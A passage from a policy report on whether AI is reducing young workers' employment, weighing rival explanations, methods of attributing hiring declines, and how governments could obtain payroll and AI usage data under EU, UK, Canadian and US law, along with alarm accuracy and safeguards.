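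That doesn't quite follow, because a correction can affect the youngest group years later. Suppose a firm normally hires ten 22-year-olds a year and nobody leaves. It hires twenty in 2021 and makes up for it by hiring none in 2023.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-year-olds hired | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff aged 22–25 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

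The youngest group returns to its normal size of 40 in 2023, then falls 25 percent below it in 2025, even though the firm resumed its usual hiring in 2024. By 2025 the large class of 2021 has turned 26 and left the group, which still lacks a class from 2023. Over-hiring followed by a pause could therefore produce a fall like the one in ADP's data, where the gap first returns to normal and then goes well past it.

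But the same firm would have 60 people aged 26 to 30 in 2026 instead of the usual 50. ADP's records show no such surplus. If anything, employment in that age group has grown less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, so over-hiring is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If it does, young workers' employment in exposed jobs should start to recover soon without any change in AI.

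### A general slowdown in hiring

In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. Since April 2023, US job openings have fallen but layoffs have stayed low. People with jobs are mostly keeping them, while people looking for a first job need an opening. The St. Louis Fed's *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* finds that when the job openings rate rises by one percentage point, unemployment falls by about 0.99 points among young adults who have left school, compared with 0.42 points among all adults.

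Employers also become choosier in a slowdown. In a model by Forsythe (2022), firms hire every applicant when applicants are scarce, but hire only experienced people when each vacancy attracts more applicants. Young people can therefore lose out to older applicants even without new technology.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens then estimated how much of the weakness came from fewer openings and how much from AI. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of recent college graduates with a job fell by 3.23 percentage points. The decline in job openings predicted a fall of 2.64 points, and growth in AI-related openings predicted a fall of 0.79. Their unemployment rose by 1.98 points. Fewer openings predicted a rise of 2.20 points and growth in AI-related openings a rise of 1.68, so the predicted effects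 of AI and the general slowdown were much closer for unemployment than for employment.

These contributions add up to more than the actual changes because other factors had the opposite effect. The largest was the decline in manufacturing jobs, which supposedly raised graduates' employment rate by 2.22 points. It is hard to see why losing factory jobs would help graduates that much, so the other contributions may not be reliable either.

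The study also can't separate AI replacing workers from a general slowdown. Its AI measure counts job ads that ask for skills such as machine learning, so it measures demand for AI specialists. If an insurer doesn't advertise for a junior analyst because a model can do the work, the missing ad counts toward the overall decline in openings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that employers have cut hiring in exposed jobs below the level needed to replace young workers who leave or grow older, but they do not see this for other groups. They also point to a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree. But their argument relies on strong growth in less exposed jobs, which appears in ADP's records but not in the American Community Survey. If the survey is right, a general slowdown could explain more of young workers' difficulties than it appears to in the payroll data.

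### Is education a rival cause or part of how AI works?

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the Stanford estimate by about half, far more than any other single control does. This result has two quite different interpretations.

Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the pandemic disrupted their schooling, so employers may find recent graduates less prepared than earlier ones. Occupations that employ many graduates would then do badly, and because most of these are also exposed to AI, AI would look responsible in a simple comparison. If so, the education share is a confounder, and the estimate of −0.091 is better.

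But AI may also hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. A high share of graduates would then be a sign that AI can do much of the work, and holding that share constant would hide part of AI's effect. In that case, −0.179 would be the better estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as a range. In their larger sample of firms, which begins in 2021, the range is wider, from −0.193 to −0.059, and the −0.059 estimate is not statistically significant. Neither end is a firm limit, because each estimate has a margin of error and another cause could be affecting both.

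More data of the same kind would not narrow the range much, because there are no graduate jobs with minimal AI exposure for comparison. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment has fallen in the most exposed and grown in the least exposed, a difference that education can't easily explain. Among occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, their employment has fallen with only small differences by exposure, which looks more like a problem for graduates in general.

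Frank and colleagues looked for signs that AI had reduced the value of what students learn. They used 3 million course syllabi to measure how much of each graduate's program covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the more exposed programs found their first jobs faster than others, whereas one would expect them to take longer if AI had made their skills redundant. But the differences were small, and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier. In the same data, the extra pay that graduates earned by entering an exposed occupation shrank by about 70 percent after the release, as one would expect if AI were hurting them.

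### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms in the same city that don't is a more promising way to isolate AI's effect than comparing occupations. Both groups of firms face the same interest rates and choose from the same graduates. Comparing occupations can't separate AI from most of the other possible causes, because those causes affect the same occupations as AI.

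In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tried to separate AI from other causes by treating firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business. They found that junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to senior employment in 2023, mainly because the firms hired more slowly. But Frank and colleagues point out that in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022. The Ramp study, which identified adopters by their payments for AI, found that the heaviest spenders hired more beginners.

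Chandar and Klein Teeselink discuss four obstacles to such comparisons in a 2026 working paper, *AI and Labor Around the World*. The most basic is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Growing firms tend to buy it, as in Ramp's data, but a struggling firm may also turn to it to save money just as it stops recruiting. Researchers need cases where firms adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, if a software company gave its customers a new AI tool in random order, researchers could compare customers who had it with those still waiting.

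Poor measurement of AI adoption also makes it harder to isolate AI's effect. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured adoption rate depends on how the survey question is worded. Job ads for AI specialists miss firms that buy finished products, and payment records miss free accounts. Such errors usually make the effect look smaller than it is. If adopters cut junior hiring by 10 percent, but a fifth of the supposed non-adopters also use AI and make the same cut, the measured difference is only 8 percentage points.

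Firms may also stop hiring in anticipation, before any record shows them using AI. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to think this is uncommon. In it, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

The fourth obstacle is that firms that adopt AI also affect firms that don't, through what economists call general equilibrium effects. If an adopter hires ten fewer graduates and a rival without AI hires those ten instead, the difference between the two firms' hiring changes by 20 jobs, although no graduate is out of work.

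Asking employers directly avoids some of these problems. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers argue that executives can single out changes due to AI, while ordinary employment figures also reflect many other shocks. But the executives have to be honest and well informed. Some companies have been accused of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts made for financial reasons.

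### What each cause should look like in the records

Each possible cause of a fall in hiring should leave a different pattern, so payroll records can help tell the causes apart. But only spending and usage records can connect the fall to AI.

| Cause | Payroll records | Spending and usage records |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Junior hiring falls most where people hand whole tasks to AI, and stays low after interest rates fall | The same firms start using AI for those tasks first, and their sales hold up |
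| Interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that depend on loans or investors, and recovers after rates fall | Firms with similar finances cut hiring equally, with or without AI |
| Remote work | Junior hiring falls most in remote teams, and recovers if they return to the office | Equally remote firms cut hiring equally, with or without AI |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Hiring falls most at firms that grew fastest in 2020–22, which later have many staff in their late twenties | Firms that over-hired equally cut hiring equally, with or without AI |
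| General slowdown | Newcomers lose out in exposed and unexposed jobs, and recover when openings do | Sales weaken along with hiring, with or without AI |
| Graduates' education | Recent graduates do worse in all kinds of jobs, and earlier graduates don't | Hiring of recent graduates falls equally, with or without AI |

ADP's payroll data fit the AI explanation fairly well. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and it kept falling after interest rates fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that explanations based on interest rates, remote work or education don't predict the link with automation.

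The last column of the AI row is largely untested because no published study has followed AI purchases, automated tasks, sales and junior hiring at the same firms over several years. Sales matter because a firm that hires fewer beginners for lack of customers also sells less, while a firm whose AI does the beginners' work can sell as much as before. Ramp's study comes closest on purchases and hiring, but it doesn't show which tasks the AI did.

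Even complete records might not identify a single cause, because one cause can start a hiring freeze and another can prolong it. If high interest rates stopped a firm's junior hiring in 2022 and AI later took over the work, lower rates would probably have restored the jobs in 2023 but might not restore them by 2026.

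## How governments could use the data and stay independent

A public body can get payroll or AI usage records in four ways. A company can share them voluntarily, sell them, let approved researchers study them under supervision, or be required by law to hand them over. The body's independence depends mainly on who can end the arrangement and who sees the raw records.

| Route | Who can end it | Who sees the raw records |
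|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | The company, at any time | Often only the company, sometimes a few officials |
| Purchase | Either side, when the contract runs out | Whoever the contract names |
| Secure research access | The company, under the terms of its agreement | Approved researchers, who cannot take the records away |
| Legal compulsion | Lawmakers or a court | Staff of the statistical agency |

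Voluntary sharing is the easiest arrangement to set up, but also the easiest for a supplier to end. ADP, for example, stopped sending its weekly data to the Fed. A purchase contract guarantees supply for a fixed term, but the supplier can charge much more at renewal if the agency has built a series that depends on the data. With secure access, researchers analyze the records inside a controlled computer system and take out only results checked for identifying details. This protects privacy well but suits occasional studies better than a monthly series.

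A law that requires a company to share its data prevents the company from withdrawing, but the company still influences what the records contain. For example, a law requiring ADP to hand over its files would not fill in the missing job titles.

### What European law allows

The most direct model is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024), which amended the EU's main law on official statistics. It lets a national statistical institute or Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ask a company for data free of charge. The data must be strictly necessary for European statistics, and either there must be no other way to get them or using them must considerably reduce the reporting required of businesses. Small companies are normally exempt.

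The company and the institute then have three months to agree on the details. If they don't, or if the company breaks the agreement, the institute can make a second request that the company has to obey. If Eurostat made the original request, the European Commission can issue a binding decision and fine the company up to €25,000 for ignoring it, or up to €50,000 for a repeat within three years. ADP takes in roughly $20 billion a year, which is more than the smaller fine every minute. Member states set their own penalties for ignoring a national institute, and these could be higher.

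Requests should normally cover non-personal data. An institute can ask for personal data only in specific circumstances, and only for categories named in other EU legislation. It could probably ask a payroll company for monthly counts of workers by age and occupation, but not for individual workers' records. The institute could calculate a kept-pace gap from the counts, but it couldn't check how the company had assigned people to occupations, and the method of assignment considerably changed some of the Stanford results.

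The institute may use the data only for statistics and may not pass them outside the European statistical system unless the company agrees. It can share non-confidential totals with a central bank, but only to improve the bank's own statistics. CASD, a French center that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, calls the amendment a major step forward (*Modification of European statistical regulation 223/09*).

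The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers more public bodies but only in cases of "exceptional need". *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, a Data Stewards article by Stefaan Verhulst, describes two kinds of such need. In a public emergency, such as a natural disaster, a public body can request even personal data, with safeguards. For a task the law assigns it, such as producing official statistics, it can request only non-personal data.

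The Commission has proposed restricting the second kind. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the change to limit access almost entirely to emergencies. *EU Data Act overhaul narrows data requests, clarifies GDPR oversight* (Tar, 2026) reports that member states also narrowed the duty to share data in a compromise text of May 29, 2026. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticized the limit and said the rules on government access lacked a clear purpose. A gradual fall in graduate hiring would be hard to present as an emergency, so if the change becomes law, statisticians studying AI and jobs would have to rely on the 2024 regulation.

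### Britain and Canada

The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 gives a similar power to the UK Statistics Authority, the parent body of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). By sending a notice, the authority can require a business to supply information the authority needs for its statistical work, including at regular intervals. Small businesses are exempt. A business that refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offense and can be fined.

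Britain also has less need for payroll companies' data, because employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority on or before payday. The ONS and the tax authority use these reports to publish monthly counts of employees by age and industry, with a first estimate a few weeks after the month ends. No company can withdraw this series, but the reports don't include occupation, so the counts can't be used to distinguish a bank's junior analysts from its young cashiers.

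The legal power to demand data may not be enough to get it. In 2018 Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, asked nine financial institutions for the banking transactions of about 500,000 people a year, without those people's consent. It relied on a law that lets it demand records from businesses. Global News reported the plan that October, causing a public outcry, and the agency put the project on hold before collecting any transactions.

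Canada's privacy commissioner investigated that plan and a related one, in which the agency had already obtained credit histories from a credit bureau. In December 2019 the commissioner reported that the agency had not broken the Privacy Act but had not shown that such intrusive collection was necessary and proportionate. The agency agreed to redesign both projects.

The agency wanted to know how households spend their money, but individual transactions reveal far more, including visits to doctors and donations to political parties. An early warning system for AI displacement needs much less data, such as one monthly figure from each bank for the share of young customers who receive a regular paycheck.

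### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires American payroll processors or AI developers to give the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) their payroll or usage records. Even the bureau's monthly survey of employers is voluntary in most states. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on workers. Most deal with measurement, training or both.

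The one that would require the most from employers is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced on November 5, 2025. Public companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to report four numbers:

- people laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people hired because of AI
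- positions left unfilled because of AI
- people being retrained because of AI

In each case, AI would have to be a substantial reason. The Labor Department would decide which private companies to include, and BLS would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, faster than the Quarterly Census. But the bill would require companies to give their industry, not the age or occupation of the people affected, and it sets no penalty for failing to report.

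The bill went to a Senate committee. In June 2026, representatives of both parties introduced a House version that would also collect data on unfilled positions and retraining (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As of August 3, a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one AI law as enacted, on a different subject. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still described the measure as a bill in Congress on December 3. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

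Warner's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), is co-sponsored by the Republican Ted Budd. It would let AI developers and their business customers voluntarily send totals to the Labor Department. These would show which tasks people use AI for, by place, age range and date. Senator Warner (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson among the bill's supporters.

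The companies understandably like the proposed database. They could decline to take part, and no federal agency could penalize them for declining. The data would have to be at least 91 days old. Companies could not submit figures about particular employers, so the database would lack the data researchers most need, which would link AI use to hiring.

The database also could not show which company supplied which figures. Suppose two companies of equal size take part, and coding makes up 50 percent of use at one and 10 percent at the other. The published figure would be 30 percent. If the first company dropped out, the figure would fall to 10 percent, and an outsider might conclude that programmers had stopped using AI.

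The bill's most useful provision may be a working group at BLS, which would develop a way to publish official data that combine age and occupation and that no company could withdraw.

A third proposal, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The White House's AI Action Plan had already called for such a hub in July 2025. Republican Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025 and promoted it with Democrat John Hickenlooper at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

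At the hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center suggested adding occupation to the wage records that employers already file. This would fill the main gap in the Quarterly Census. Since the Census Bureau already joins similar records to workers' ages, it could then count nearly every young programmer on a payroll. Employers would have to classify their staff by occupation, and the figures would still arrive months late.

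Palagashvili also suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to data on their hiring and wages. The Census Bureau runs the survey and has the wage records, so it could compare young people's hiring at firms that use AI and firms that don't, without asking any company for its data.

### Asking employers whether AI was the reason

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires large employers to notify workers and the state before mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York began asking on its WARN form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box have to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little more than a year, and none cited AI, according to the National Law Review.

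If AI had contributed to one in 20 of these companies' layoffs, and every company had answered honestly, the chance of getting no ticks from 160 companies would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 0.03 percent. If it had contributed to one in 100, the chance would be about 20 percent. So either AI played a part in very few of these layoffs, or some companies did not report it.

Elsewhere, companies have been much more willing to mention AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. AI accounted for 142,393 of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all announced cuts, Giella reports.

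Goldman's total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even if all of those 5,000 were correctly attributed to AI, it accounts for only about 0.3 percent of layoffs over the period.

A company may raise its share price by telling investors that AI is cutting costs, but it can only hurt itself by telling a state agency that software replaced 200 people. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions the risk to a company's reputation. It also notes that layoffs are hard to trace to new technology because firms can take decades to reorganize around it.

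Even an honest employer may not know how many of its layoffs AI caused. An insurer might lose a tenth of its customers, install a chatbot and lay off 60 claims clerks. Its managers may not know whether they would have cut 40 of those jobs or all 60 without the chatbot. Under New York's wording, AI "contributed" to the layoffs, but under the Senate bill, the insurer would have to decide how many were "substantially due" to AI.

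California has chosen a third standard. Governor Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026 that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly totals. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 also adds a question about AI to layoff notices. Adding up the states' figures would mix different definitions. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked senators at the July hearing to set common definitions.

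Layoff notices don't record reduced hiring, whatever definition they use. If a bank with 5,000 employees cuts its graduate intake from 200 to 80, it lays off nobody and files no notice. Payroll data show this kind of harm among young workers, so the problem could grow without appearing in the notices.

The Senate bill goes further and covers unfilled positions, but only those that someone held in the previous quarter. The bank might have to report the jobs left open when it promotes last year's graduates and doesn't replace them, but it wouldn't have to report canceling a planned expansion of its graduate program.

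New York's legislature has also passed an AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in early September.

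Annual reports would be too slow for an early warning, and they would still depend on employers' explanations. Governments would do better to ask employers for facts they can look up, such as how many people under 26 they hired in each occupation and when they began paying for AI. Statisticians could then compare employers and judge the cause themselves.

### How much to trust an alarm

Suppose a labor ministry sets up an alert that triggers whenever young workers' employment in an occupation falls far enough behind. Before looking at the data, its economists put the chance that AI is displacing workers in any given occupation at 10 percent. The alert triggers in 80 percent of the occupations where AI is displacing workers and in 10 percent of those where it isn't.

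Out of 1,000 occupations, 100 would have real displacement and the alarm would ring for 80 of them. It would also ring for 90 of the other 900. The chance that a ringing alarm is right is therefore

80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47 percent.

An alarm that seems quite accurate would be wrong slightly more than half the times it went off, because occupations without displacement are much more common than those with it. If the economists had assumed a 2 percent starting chance of displacement, the alarm would be right only 14 percent of the times it went off.

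A second alarm with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would confirm 64 of the 80 correct alarms and only 9 of the 90 false ones. When both ring, the chance of real displacement is 64 ÷ 73, or about 88 percent. If only the first rings, the chance drops to 16 percent.

The gain depends on the errors being unrelated. If the second alarm repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 45 false alarms would remain instead of 9, and the chance would be about 59 percent (64 ÷ 109). If the second alarm always matched the first, the chance would stay at 47 percent.

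Data from two payroll companies would share many errors. The studies of ADP's and Gusto's records use similar exposure scores, and a rise in interest rates could make both companies' clients stop hiring at the same time. State hiring records would correct for the peculiarities of one company's clients, but not for the effect of interest rates. A much better second warning would be evidence that hiring fell more at firms that had adopted AI than at similar firms that hadn't, because that evidence would have different sources of error.

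The 80 and 10 percent figures are invented. Nobody knows the real rates, because researchers have no confirmed cases of AI displacement to test an alarm on. Checking every month also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each month carried an independent 10 percent chance of one, an occupation with no displacement would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring several bad months in a row would reduce that risk but delay the warning.

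### Matching the response to the evidence

A 47 percent chance can justify some responses and not others. What matters is how much a government would waste if the alarm were false and how much good it would do if the alarm were right. A response is worth trying when the chance of real displacement exceeds

waste ÷ (waste + net benefit).

The amounts below are hypothetical.

| Response | Waste if the alarm is false | Net benefit if it is right | Chance needed |
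|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement | $10 million | $190 million | 5% |
| Retraining fund | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
| Special income support | $8 billion | $2 billion | 80% |

With these amounts, one alarm would justify more measurement and a retraining fund. Two independent alarms would also justify income support, but two alarms that shared half their errors would not.

Governments could also interview people whom existing data miss. If an interview cost $200, a survey of 5,000 recent graduates in exposed fields would cost $1 million. It could show within weeks whether they had found other work, gone back to university or given up looking.

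Retraining takes longer to organize, which is a reason to arrange funding before the evidence is complete. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, described in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would create a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI. Such a fund could release small amounts after one alarm and more after official records confirmed it. But retraining people for the wrong jobs is also harmful, and which occupations appear most exposed depends on which usage data is chosen.

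Income support needs less evidence about AI than the table suggests, because it can help people however they lost their jobs. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in October, would guarantee at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state. It would also provide wages for people in retraining and a separate allowance for jobseekers. Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

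That trigger uses an official statistic, so no company could switch it off, but it would respond only to a disaster. Even if the whole Stanford gap applied nationally and all the missing young workers were looking for work, unemployment would rise only from 4.0 to about 4.5 percent.

Governments could sensibly use private data to trigger cheap, temporary measures, such as surveys and small training grants, and tie legal entitlements to official data. Losing a data supplier would then interrupt an investigation but not anyone's benefits. However, some people would have to wait for help until official records caught up. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to adopt policies that can help workers now. That argument is strongest for measures that would be worth having even if AI turned out not to be causing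 the job losses.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A government that decides to use private data can write protections into its contracts and laws. Each has a price.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company ending the series | More contracts, and records that don't match |
| Benchmarking to official counts | Mistaking a company's growth for the economy's | Delay, and no correction by age or occupation |
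| Thresholds fixed in advance | Choosing the alarm level after seeing the data | Missing harm that nobody expected |
| Company review limited to confidentiality | Companies blocking bad news | Some companies may refuse to take part |
| Notice before withdrawal | A sudden gap in the data | A higher price or a shorter contract |
| Publication by a statistical agency | Selective or privileged release | Staff, money and slower publication |

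An agency with records from several payroll companies could also follow firms that switch between them, for example from ADP to Gusto. The Stanford study has to leave such firms out. To link a firm's records across payroll companies, the agency would need a common identifier for each employer.

A threshold works only if the method used to calculate the figure stays the same. If a law had released money when Stanford's headline figure passed 18 percent, nobody could have said whether the change in hiring or the change in method had triggered the payment. An agency that wanted to improve its method could publish both the old and new versions for a year and let only the old one trigger payments during that year, though it would have to pay for two sets of calculations.

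The contract should also specify who decides what is confidential. The company could have 30 days to point out any figure that might identify a person or a client, and the agency would then make the final decision and publish. If the company made that decision, it could call almost any embarrassing result confidential.

Twelve months' notice from a supplier would give an agency time to find another one and compare the two data series before the first ended. The agency should also have the right to keep the records it has already received. Otherwise it could lose them when the supplier leaves, and would have no earlier data to link to the new supplier's figures.

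A statistical agency publishes figures on a fixed calendar and gives everyone access at the same moment. This doesn't protect the figures from politicians, as the firing of the BLS commissioner and the 2025 shutdown showed. The EU's 2024 regulation calls for governments to choose the heads of statistical offices by professional criteria and to justify any early dismissal. A private series that continued during a shutdown would also provide some protection, so an agency might let its data suppliers keep publishing their own estimates.

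### Privacy and companies' objections

Because payroll records can identify people even without their names, agencies usually hide any figure that covers too few people. But the main reason to use payroll data is to see small groups. Stanford's dashboard panel had about 340,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in 730 occupations. That averages 466 per occupation, but only about nine per occupation in each state. If an agency hid every figure based on fewer than ten people, most of the state-level detail would disappear.

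The agency could instead keep the detailed records inside a secure system and publish figures only for broader groups. Workers would then have to trust its staff. In the United States, disclosing information that an agency collected under a promise of statistical confidentiality is a felony that carries up to five years in prison. The EU regulation requires agencies to replace names in personal data with codes, and forbids using personal data collected for statistics to make decisions about individuals. A tax inspector, for example, could not use the payroll files to check one person's income.

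Companies also object to the cost. The EU regulation makes the data free but lets member states pay for any special processing, on the reasoning that official statistics are a public good. Lithuania objected even to this compensation and asked for the clause to be deleted, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement by Lithuania*. A payroll company would probably consider the compensation too small, since it sells some of its data and would be giving the same product away.

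Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A rival could use monthly counts by region and industry to see where a payroll company is winning clients. Publishing one combined figure for several suppliers would hide this, but outsiders could not then tell when one supplier's records were wrong. The agency could check each supplier separately and publish a warning when their figures diverged, without naming the company responsible.

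AI developers' contracts may also promise business customers confidentiality. The Workforce Transparency Act would exempt anything such a contract covers, so a developer could use its own terms to decide how much the government can learn. A narrower exemption could protect what a customer typed into the model but still allow a count of the customers in each industry that had used it for customer service.
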